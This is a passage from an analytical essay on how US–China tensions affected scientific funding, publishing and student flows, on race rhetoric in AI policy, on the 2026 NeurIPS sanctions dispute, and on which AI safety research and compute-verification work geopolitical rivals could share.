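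After tensions rose, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal money per year than the others. Their funding from all sources was about 11% lower, though the evidence for that figure is weaker. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others.

Some of the missing federal money probably went to scientists in the comparison group. If so, the 17.5% gap overstates what the first group lost, and it is a poor measure of how much American science lost in total. The data also cover only grants awarded, not applications, so agencies may have turned these scientists down more often, or the scientists may have applied less. Li and colleagues cite survey evidence that senior scientists became less likely to apply for federal grants.

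The scientists with Chinese co-authors also changed topics more than the others. Li and colleagues measured this by checking whether a scientist's new papers cited the same journals as the earlier ones. Their example is Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose case prosecutors dropped. He moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

Scientists who moved further from their old topics lost less funding. Among those who had changed topic, there was no clear difference in federal funding between scientists with Chinese co-authors and the rest. But changing topic did not protect everyone:

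| Group | Did changing topic go with smaller losses of federal funding? |
|---|---|
| Scientists in less sensitive fields | Yes |
| Scientists in sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware | No, their losses were larger |
| Scientists of Asian descent | No clear sign |
| Senior scientists | Yes |
| Early-career scientists | No clear sign |

This doesn't prove that changing topic saved anyone's funding, because scientists chose whether to switch. A senior professor with a large laboratory can take up a new subject more easily than a beginner, and might have kept more grants anyway.

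Scientists who change topic also make less use of their expertise. Someone who has studied semiconductors for 20 years knows much less about fluids, and Li and colleagues find that papers further from a scientist's earlier work get fewer citations. When an expert leaves semiconductors to avoid suspicion, the United States loses expertise in a field it considers vital to its competition with China.

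### Fear or formal rules

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility, more than any formal rule, drove students and researchers away. They first point out that enrolment and output began to fall in 2016, before the China Initiative, the NIH investigations and new visa limits for Chinese students in sensitive fields, which all came in 2018.

Neither rules nor hostility easily explains the early start. Most students who began an American doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, before the first primary votes. Papers published in 2016 mostly report work from earlier years. Jia and colleagues find no fall in citations until 2019. Some of what Flynn and colleagues measure may therefore have begun for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

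Their second piece of evidence is that the effects reached people with no obvious reason to fear an investigation. Enrolment fell by 3.9 points among ethnically Chinese students who had studied in China, and by 2.3 points among those who had not. Established researchers with Chinese names published about 8% less whether or not they had ties to China, such as a co-author, a grant or a former address there. Researchers with a Chinese surname but a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in the United States, published about 5% less.

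Some of this could happen without fear. Flynn and colleagues point out that professors of Chinese origin may rely more on Chinese doctoral students, who do much of the work in many laboratories. If fewer students come, these professors will publish less even if they feel safe.

Jia and colleagues' figures are also hard to reconcile with a large loss among all scientists of Chinese origin. In their comparison group of scientists with no recent co-authors in China, citations to those with Asian surnames rose by about 10% after 2018 relative to the others. Those surnames include Korean and Indian ones, and a loss that began in 2016 would already have lowered the pre-2018 baseline. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that the damage extended far beyond people who worked with China.

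Differences between states are a third piece of evidence. Enrolment of ethnically Chinese students fell by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states and hardly changed in Democratic-leaning ones, although visa rules are the same in both. Flynn and colleagues also obtained application records from one university of each kind. Applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third, relative to other applicants, at the university in the Republican-leaning state, and did not fall at the other. Visa officers and admissions committees can't have caused that drop, because the students never applied.

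This is probably their best evidence, although two universities can't represent the whole country. The states may also differ in relevant ways besides politics. Many of the most famous American universities are in Democratic-leaning states, and Chinese students with better options elsewhere may have given up the less famous ones first.

Flynn and colleagues also cite figures showing no jump in visa refusals for Chinese students in 2016, compared with other foreign students.

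Surveys show that many scientists were afraid. In a 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li, 51% of Chinese scientists in the United States reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent for a 2023 paper, *Caught in the crossfire*. Flynn and colleagues report that 72% of the respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were fearful of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may be more likely to answer such a survey, and many people who think about leaving do not leave.

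The NIH has accepted part of this criticism. Monica Bertagnolli, then its director, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politicisation of health research.

There is strong evidence of a chilling effect well beyond the people under investigation. The evidence that hostility mattered more than policy is weaker. Their effects are hard to separate after 2018, because a prosecution is an act of policy that also frightens other researchers who read about it.

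### Whether China lost too

Flynn and colleagues found no clear fall in the output of scientists in China. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans did suffer. The two studies compared different people over different periods.

| | Flynn and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Affected group in China | 5,983 scientists who mostly cited American rather than British papers | 23,662 scientists with American but no European co-authors |
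| Comparison group in China | 5,994 scientists who mostly cited British rather than American papers | 17,858 scientists with European but no American co-authors |
| Last year of data | 2019 | 2021 |
| Number of papers | Down 2.4%, possibly by chance | Down 2.4% |
| Quality of papers | No clear change after weighting by the journal's impact | 9% fewer in top journals, 6% fewer citations |

Aghion and colleagues find a loss of 0.074 papers a year, or 2.4% of the average of 3.06. Flynn and colleagues' estimate is the same size, but their sample is smaller and their result could easily be chance.

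The studies disagree mainly about quality, perhaps partly because they cover different periods. Flynn and colleagues' data end about a year after the China Initiative began, when many papers from earlier joint projects were still coming out. Aghion and colleagues find a loss of citations that was, if anything, still growing in 2021.

The two studies also measure different losses. A Chinese chemist who relies on American papers can still download them after relations worsen, but one who relies on an American co-author may lose a partner, a laboratory and some funding. The scientists whom Aghion and colleagues studied found as many new co-authors as before, but the new ones had weaker publication records.

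The loss also depended on what the American co-authors had contributed. Chinese scientists published 23% fewer papers in top journals if their American co-authors were mainly last authors, who probably ran the laboratory. There was no measurable decline for those whose American co-authors were mainly middle authors, who usually had supporting roles.

A third possible explanation is the way Flynn and colleagues matched the two groups. Suppose scientists in group A always publish two papers a year, while those in group B average one but sometimes publish two. A study that includes only people who published two papers last year will select the members of B who had an unusually good year. The next year they fall back to one. If a new policy cuts group A from two papers to one that same year, both groups drop equally and the study finds no effect.

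Aghion and colleagues describe this problem in another study that found smaller losses in China. Flynn and colleagues also matched their Chinese scientists partly on output from 2013 to 2015, which could have hidden a loss if the scientists who relied on American papers were normally more productive.

In Aghion and colleagues' study, citations to the two groups had already begun to diverge before the policy changed, so the 6% fall in citations is doubtful. The 9% fall in top-journal papers is more reliable because that measure shows no such early difference.

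China's total loss is much harder to estimate. The scientists in Aghion and colleagues' affected group together published 355 fewer top-journal papers a year, about 1% of China's total, but that group excludes most of the Chinese scientists who worked with Americans. Assuming that the others lost in proportion to the fall in joint work, Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. That loss of 12,000 papers may be far too high an estimate, because the scientists they studied depended unusually heavily on Americans, and American policy may not have caused all of the fall in joint work.

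### Which country lost more

There is some evidence that the investigations harmed research in both countries, but harmed China's more. An official who cares only about the American lead could approve of that result. Jia and colleagues compared the growth of research in China and the United States with that in 48 other countries. Both countries grew more slowly in the fields where the NIH investigations seemed to do the most damage, and the relationship was stronger for China. Aghion and colleagues report that 146,000 scientists in China had American co-authors in 2018, while 99,000 in the United States had Chinese ones.

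Flynn and colleagues' results suggest large losses in the United States and little change in China. They also include students who never came to the United States, whom studies of established scientists miss. A talented student who goes to Britain instead of the United States is a loss to American science, even if China gains nothing.

No study measures losses of people, papers and grants on a single scale, so it is unclear whether the United States or China lost more. Other countries may have gained from both countries' losses. Aghion and colleagues think Europe may have gained the most, and Flynn and colleagues find students moving to other English-speaking countries. Comparing only the United States and China would miss any such gains.

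### The pandemic, China's rise and names

The pandemic closed China's borders and disrupted laboratories soon after the investigations began, so it could have caused some of these losses. It can't explain Flynn and colleagues' results, because their data end in 2019. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the NIH study, reports that the fall in citations was already clear in 2019. The fall was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the pandemic alone would not explain.

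Two of the three years after the investigations began were pandemic years, so the pandemic may have caused some of the estimated loss. Aghion and colleagues' comparison with Europe helps separate the two effects, because China's closed borders kept out Europeans as well as Americans. Between 2017 and 2021, the American contribution to Chinese papers fell from 3.5% to 2.4%, while the European contribution stayed at 2.4%.

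Flynn and colleagues find no increase in ethnically Chinese students enrolling in China after 2016, which is evidence against another possible cause, that more students wanted to stay at home as China's universities improved. Indian students did not take a larger share of American places either, as they might have if they were crowding Chinese students out.

It is harder to rule out that Chinese scientists cite less American work because China's own research has improved. Flynn and colleagues found that the American share of references in Chinese papers fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share after 2016. They chose Britain for comparison because better Chinese research should displace British papers too.

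But the American share was much larger to begin with. Their averages imply that about 21.7% of the references were to American papers and 3.5% to British ones. If better Chinese research had cut both shares by the same proportion, 7.6%, the American share would have fallen by 1.65 points and the British share by 0.27. The gap would have shrunk by about 1.4 points, as it did, even if political tension had no effect. However, the gap was steady before 2016, although Chinese science had been improving for years, and a gradual improvement doesn't easily explain a sudden break.

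All the studies that use ethnicity have to guess it, mostly from names. Jia and colleagues' method can't distinguish Chinese surnames from Korean or Indian ones. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller rather than create a false one. If suspicion cut Chinese scientists' output by 10%, but a fifth of those labeled Chinese were really Korean and unaffected, the measured fall would be only 8%.

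Researchers can use names to identify people whom others might suspect, but these people may also differ from the comparison group in field, family ties abroad or the students they attract. Even if the names classify everyone correctly, a difference between the groups doesn't prove that suspicion caused it.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies isolates AI. Jia and colleagues cover mainly medicine and the life sciences, and the other publication studies combine many fields. Still, two findings give reason to expect strong effects in AI. Li and colleagues find that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields including engineering and computing. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) reports that computer scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey were the most likely to feel unsafe and unwelcome.

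Computing also depends more on joint work than medicine does. In the earlier version of Jia and colleagues' study, joint US–China papers made up 9.2% of papers in computing, 6.5% in biology and 2.2% in clinical science. The study found larger losses in fields with more joint work.

AI researchers have more alternatives to a federal grant than other scientists do. A professor who loses one can often find work at a technology company, which may also provide computing power. Of the 100 Chinese AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. That is not a mass departure, but the count excludes students who decided not to come to the United States.

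The closest look at computing is Wang's list of 1,078 professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities in 2024. About half had started within the previous seven years, and nearly half of those hired in 2024 worked on AI. Wang concludes that tensions have made experienced professors harder to keep, though less so in AI than in some other areas.

The list can't support that conclusion by itself because it describes one moment and has no comparison group. If a department doubles in size in seven years, half its professors will be new even if nobody has left, and interest in AI has given universities a good reason to hire.

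The usual counts of papers in top journals also miss much of the best AI research, which appears at conferences such as NeurIPS. Most of the data end before the boom in large language models raised salaries and political attention. The chilling effect very likely exists in AI too, but the 8% loss of output and the 17.5% loss of funding are not estimates of its size there.

### What the United States gained in security

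None of these studies measures how much theft or military help the investigations prevented, and the decline in joint papers doesn't measure it either. Flynn and colleagues say governments must weigh the harm to science against national security, but they estimate only the harm.

In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued that the programme had found too little illegal activity to justify the money it spent and the distress it caused, and almost no transfer of trade secrets. This is an opinion, based only on what investigators found. A supporter could answer that the programme's main benefit was to deter theft, and that the thefts it prevented would not appear in those findings.

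The investigations may also have made scientists more honest about second jobs and foreign grants, which helps funding agencies even when nobody has stolen anything.

The studies can't measure deterrence, but they show whose research suffered. Jia and colleagues find losses across most institutions and in many fields with little connection to national security. If Flynn and colleagues are right, the losses extended to researchers who had no working ties to China, and so no Chinese partner to pass anything to.

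Suppose an investigation leads 1,000 scientists to give up joint projects, and ten of them would have passed on something harmful. All of the security benefit comes from stopping those ten. A narrower policy that stopped the same ten but scared off only 90 others would give the country the same protection and keep 900 of the projects. Clear disclosure rules could help, since a scientist who knows exactly what to report has less reason to abandon a lawful project.

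## Does talk of a race change how governments and scientists behave?

If Flynn and colleagues are right, hostile talk kept some Chinese students away from American universities even though no rule barred them. Some scholars think American talk of a race to superintelligence could push the Chinese government into a race it had not planned to join. The main reply is that China was already competing hard and Americans are only describing what they see.

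### How the race became an American theme

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored magazine article that the contest over AI was at least as important as the space race.

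Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, gave an early warning about talk of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They worried that such talk, like an actual race, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. But they thought the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

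CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races at once, rather than a single contest between two countries, because AI is software with broad civilian uses and many countries can develop it.

In Washington, the view of AI as a race between two countries prevailed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan that July by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

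Talk of an AI race was still common in 2026. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote of two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers (Ferguson 2026). In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote.

### What companies asked for

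Companies have cited the race to argue for very different policies. Most of these examples come from Transformer's account, and the last two from Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
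| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill that would have required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | No sales of advanced chips to China |
| 2025 | Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD | Wider exports of American technology, though not of the most advanced chips |

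Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

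The influence of lobbyists' warnings about China on AI regulation can be exaggerated. The proposed federal ban on state AI laws failed despite such warnings. California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. It is also hard to know whether lobbyists changed politicians' minds or supplied arguments to those who already agreed. And a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

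Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The claim depends on the assumptions that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving faster without them makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three, arguing that rivals catch up within months, that good rules can encourage innovation, and that AI without safeguards helps people who want to build biological weapons or break into computers. His argument about innovation is the weakest, because most research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

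### The argument that China is not racing to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. By then the race story had become more specific, claiming that China is trying to reach superintelligence first to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

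Ó hÉigeartaigh considers talk of a race a fiction mainly in what it claims China is doing. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he accepts that AI might one day allow whoever is ahead to stay ahead indefinitely. If Chinese leaders were counting on such an advantage, one would expect them to make superintelligence a national goal and concentrate resources on it.

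There is little public sign that talk of a race has led China's government to prioritise artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its most comprehensive AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The programme aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to deal with an ageing population. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but the wording is cautious. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests something useful in many industries more than a machine that surpasses people.

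In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. They argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies.

Public documents are limited evidence, since a government seeking a decisive weapon might keep quiet about it. But a project on the scale that Silicon Valley thinks necessary would be hard to hide. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

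### The reply that the contest is real

People who find the race language fair can point to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which it announced before most American officials were talking about a race. In April 2018, Defense One complained that the United States still had no AI strategy.

China has also spent heavily. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of finance for the AI industry over five years. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu also want to build AGI.

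China is also becoming more self-reliant in chips. Nvidia's share of the AI processors shipped to China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research company IDC in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments from a year earlier. Because Nvidia's processors are generally more powerful, these unit counts overstate how much computing power comes from Chinese designs.

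Mark Kennedy, who directs a centre on strategic competition in Washington, blames China for much of the division. His *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025) cites laws that compel companies to share sensitive data with the state, and the Chinese army's use of civilian technology. On this view, American chip controls are a sensible response to Chinese conduct and would be needed even if nobody called the contest a race. China also restricts its own citizens, according to InfoCom, which reports that new rules let officials stop them from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten its industrial or technological security.

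All this shows that China wants to lead in AI and to stop depending on the United States, but not that it is racing for permanent domination. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry is inevitable for now, so the two sides of this debate disagree less than their language suggests.

The difference in motive matters a great deal for diplomacy, because a government that wants AI for economic growth has more reason to accept limits on the most dangerous systems than one that hopes to use them to rule. An American official may still reasonably think the difference matters little, since if a Chinese company built superintelligence to sell cloud services, the Chinese government could use it too.

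### How a false belief could become true

Critics fear that the story of a race to superintelligence could cause the race it describes. This could happen in five steps:

1. American officials and companies say China is racing to build AI that would let it dominate.
2. The US government restricts chip sales, spends more on military AI and drops safety rules that might slow American companies.
3. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants domination for itself.
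4. They put more money into the most advanced AI and listen less to colleagues who advise caution.
5. Americans cite the extra spending as proof that China was racing all along.

Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School, think talk of an AI race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Grace Werner warns that Chinese leaders might act first if they took talk of Western domination seriously.

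Some evidence supports the third step. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as a sign of wider American power, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), even though a private company had built the program and its best-known achievement was winning a game. But they were reacting to a demonstration, not a speech, so a rival may learn more from American companies' products than from how American politicians describe them.

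There is less evidence for the fourth step. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's account. At the same conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced an international AI governance plan that called for safe and controllable AI, so advocates of caution had not lost the argument.

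The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to a race would hardly have agreed to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was any other nation setting the global standard. Despite this race language, by November he was describing plans to exchange methods for testing models with China.

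Talk of a race can start this spiral only if each country would hold back when it trusted the other to do the same, as in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, the United States needed to be 75% sure that China would hold back, so alarming speeches that cut its confidence from 80% to 70% would lead it to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because each country would race whatever it expected the other to do.

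### Telling cause from description

China was trying to depend less on foreign technology by the mid-2010s and announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, so American race talk did not create either aim. That rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument, but race talk could still have helped create a later interest in AGI. The cautious line in the 2026 five-year plan came after years of American talk about AGI, but also after ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, which would have interested Chinese planners anyway.

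It is harder to separate the effects of what Americans said from the effects of what they did. A country that can't buy advanced chips has a reason to make them, whether or not anyone talks of a race. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that American limits on chips are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. That supports the idea of a spiral, but it is an argument against export controls rather than against calling the competition a race.

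The H200 sale is a partial test of whether China seeks self-reliance mainly in reaction to American restrictions. Beijing avoided buying the chips even after Washington relaxed a restriction, which fits better with China seeking self-reliance regardless. But Chinese officials may have refused the chips because they expected Washington to change its mind again, in which case earlier American policy was still influencing them.

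Records of Chinese officials' private discussions would help more. The critics' case would be strong if those officials justified spending to one another by quoting American speeches, and weak if they cited growth and an ageing workforce, the reasons given in the public documents.

Researchers could measure how race language affects opinion by describing the same joint project to two random groups, calling the relationship a race for only one of them, and asking both whether the project should go ahead. Such evidence is scarce, and results from ordinary voters might not apply to officials. The role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran cannot show this effect, because the organisers did not compare games that used race language with games that avoided it. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible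 than either country.

The available evidence that race talk has shaped American policy debates is stronger than the evidence that it has changed China's aims. American lobbyists and politicians openly cite the race as their reason for supporting or opposing a law. China's main aims predate the talk of a race, and American restrictions on chips probably mattered more than speeches.

### The NeurIPS dispute

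A dispute over NeurIPS in March 2026 shows how scientists can react to an unintended hostile signal. The California foundation that runs the conference has to obey US sanctions law. On 23 March it published a handbook for authors, which said it could not accept papers from anyone on the US Specially Designated Nationals sanctions list, or from anyone affiliated with them.

The handbook also linked to a government search tool that covers many other restrictions. If the rule included those restrictions, it excluded major companies such as Huawei and the image-recognition company SenseTime. It is unclear how many Chinese institutions it would have barred. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* gives a figure of 873, while The Wire China writes of dozens.

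The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by telling Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop working for the conference, for instance as reviewers. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which was a serious threat because Chinese universities often use the list to judge researchers' work. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott as well.

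On 27 March the organisers apologised. In a statement on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, they said the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the corrected policy matched that of earlier years and of other international conferences. According to The Wire China, they said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers.

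On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It said it would instead support domestic conferences and foreign ones it considered open and fair. It also said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its own evaluations, although individual scientific societies could still judge their academic value. CAST kept this policy after the apology.

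The sequence resembles the first part of the spiral. A cautious reading of American law looked like deliberate exclusion, and the Chinese response outlasted the mistake. The spiral stopped there because the organisers corrected the rule instead of retaliating. No one at NeurIPS appears to have been thinking about a race with China. But the sanctions came out of the rivalry, and Chinese scientists had good reason to worry that a future government might make the wider ban compulsory.

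### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

Authors had until May to decide whether to submit. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues would not, because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another, whose co-authors came from several countries and companies, was still undecided.

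It is too early to say how much participation fell, because the main conference does not open in Sydney until 6 December 2026, and smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris follow on 9 December. Workshop proposals rose to 477, which NeurIPS (2026) calls a significant increase, but the organisers did not break the total down by country. The programme includes Liu Tie-Yan, who used to work at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. He is the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in China, according to the Chinese news site NetEase (网易, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人*, 2026). At least one prominent researcher has therefore ignored the boycott, but his decision is weak evidence of how thousands of less secure colleagues behaved.

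Submissions to another conference suggest that official disapproval has a limited effect on researchers. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, yet Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to the 2026 meeting than researchers from any other country, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. But a lower rating is a milder deterrent than a boycott and an announcement that papers will not count.

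When the NeurIPS figures appear, the change in China's share of authors since 2025 will be a misleading measure of the boycott's effect, because Chinese AI research is growing. 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) reports that Chinese papers dominated ICML, a similar conference whose authors had submitted their work before the dispute. Suppose China's share of authors falls from 41% to 38% at NeurIPS but rises from 40% to 44% at comparable conferences. The boycott would seem to have lowered China's NeurIPS share by seven points instead of three. Even if that share stayed the same, the boycott might have kept many people away.

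### Towards separate conferences

Within about two weeks of the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

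A new conference usually struggles because researchers want to go where their colleagues already go. Even if all of them are willing to switch, none will if each waits for the others. A national body that pays for travel and evaluates scientists can solve this by getting many of them to switch at once. CAST has now used both powers against NeurIPS, though only for one year's conference.

China also has enough researchers to fill its own conferences. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which uses Carnegie's sample of NeurIPS authors, reports that five of the ten institutions with the most leading AI researchers in 2025 were Chinese universities, up from two in 2022. About 97% of the authors working in China earned their first degree there. It would be harder to replace Chinese authors at American conferences than American authors at Chinese ones.

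Other research bodies are already separate. In February 2025, China launched an AI safety association as a counterpart to the government institutes that test AI models in other countries. Those institutes' international network had left out Chinese institutions. The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading non-profit laboratory, on its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

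Publishing is less divided so far. The Association for Computing Machinery, based in New York, published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40% of them had a corresponding author in China. If more of that work moved to Chinese conferences, Americans would have to travel there to discuss it with the authors. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, says people already worry about whether to give a talk at a Chinese university.

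## Can the two countries cooperate on AI safety while competing?

The United States and China both have reason to cooperate on AI safety research, which tries to stop AI systems from causing harm. If a powerful system escaped human control, both countries could suffer, and any government without a fully zero-sum view would care about a disaster that hurt both equally. But safety research can also improve AI, which complicates sharing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use this to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, including military ones.

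Safety tests can also reveal secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. An American laboratory that gave the full test to a Chinese one would pass on some of that knowledge.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival:

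1. The research may make the most advanced AI more capable, including in harmful ways.
2. It may help the rival's AI more than one's own.
3. It may expose secrets about other technology. Researchers who estimate how much damage AI could do to a power grid, for example, need to know the grid's weaknesses.
4. It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

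They then apply these risks to four kinds of safety work. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Area | Example | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about an AI system or data centre | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Better |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | A common form for reporting AI incidents | Better |
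| Infrastructure: shared tools and computers | A computer cluster for safety experiments | Worse |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Testing whether a model gives useful advice on making a weapon | Worse |

Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Their main danger is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own products. A shared computer cluster is riskier because the machines that run safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Some infrastructure carries little risk, such as Inspect, British government software for testing AI models, which contains no national secrets.

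These ratings are reasoned opinions, not measurements. Two of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, so they have an interest in finding that cooperation is possible. The paper also doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas. Sharing a protocol that records only what both countries already know is safe, but neither learns much from it.

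Sometimes a country benefits from sharing a safety method with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could start a nuclear war alone. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share a method for stopping AI from copying or improving itself without permission, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive.

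American safety researchers already work with Chinese ones. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues find that it has stayed ahead. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures also leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they are weak evidence of how much the two countries have cooperated since ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

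### Putting verification to the test

The two governments could agree to report every very large training run, and their engineers could work together on a device that records how much computing a data centre does.

A device that counts a chip's operations would be unlikely to make AI more capable, because the count doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. Some other kinds of verification might make AI more capable, because engineers who try to prove mathematically how a program will behave can discover abilities that its makers didn't know about.

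Verification would do little to help one side catch up, as long as it only confirmed what the other had already declared. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish confirming that a company trained a model on a named dataset from finding out what data it used. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity, similarly limits what countries can learn about one another. The parties fixed the resolution of the aircraft's sensors in advance, and the country being observed can inspect the aircraft before it takes off.

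Protecting secrets would be harder. Engineers designing the device might need to know how the other side's chips work, and inspectors reading it could see the building's security systems. A device that worked with any chip would partly solve the first problem.

A dishonest engineer could also build in a flaw that lets their own country fake a low reading. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the design and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

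Developing such a device is much less risky than using it. Two universities could design one with ordinary commercial chips and publish the design, and no company would have to let a foreign inspector into its data centre.

### What the two sides had agreed before 2026

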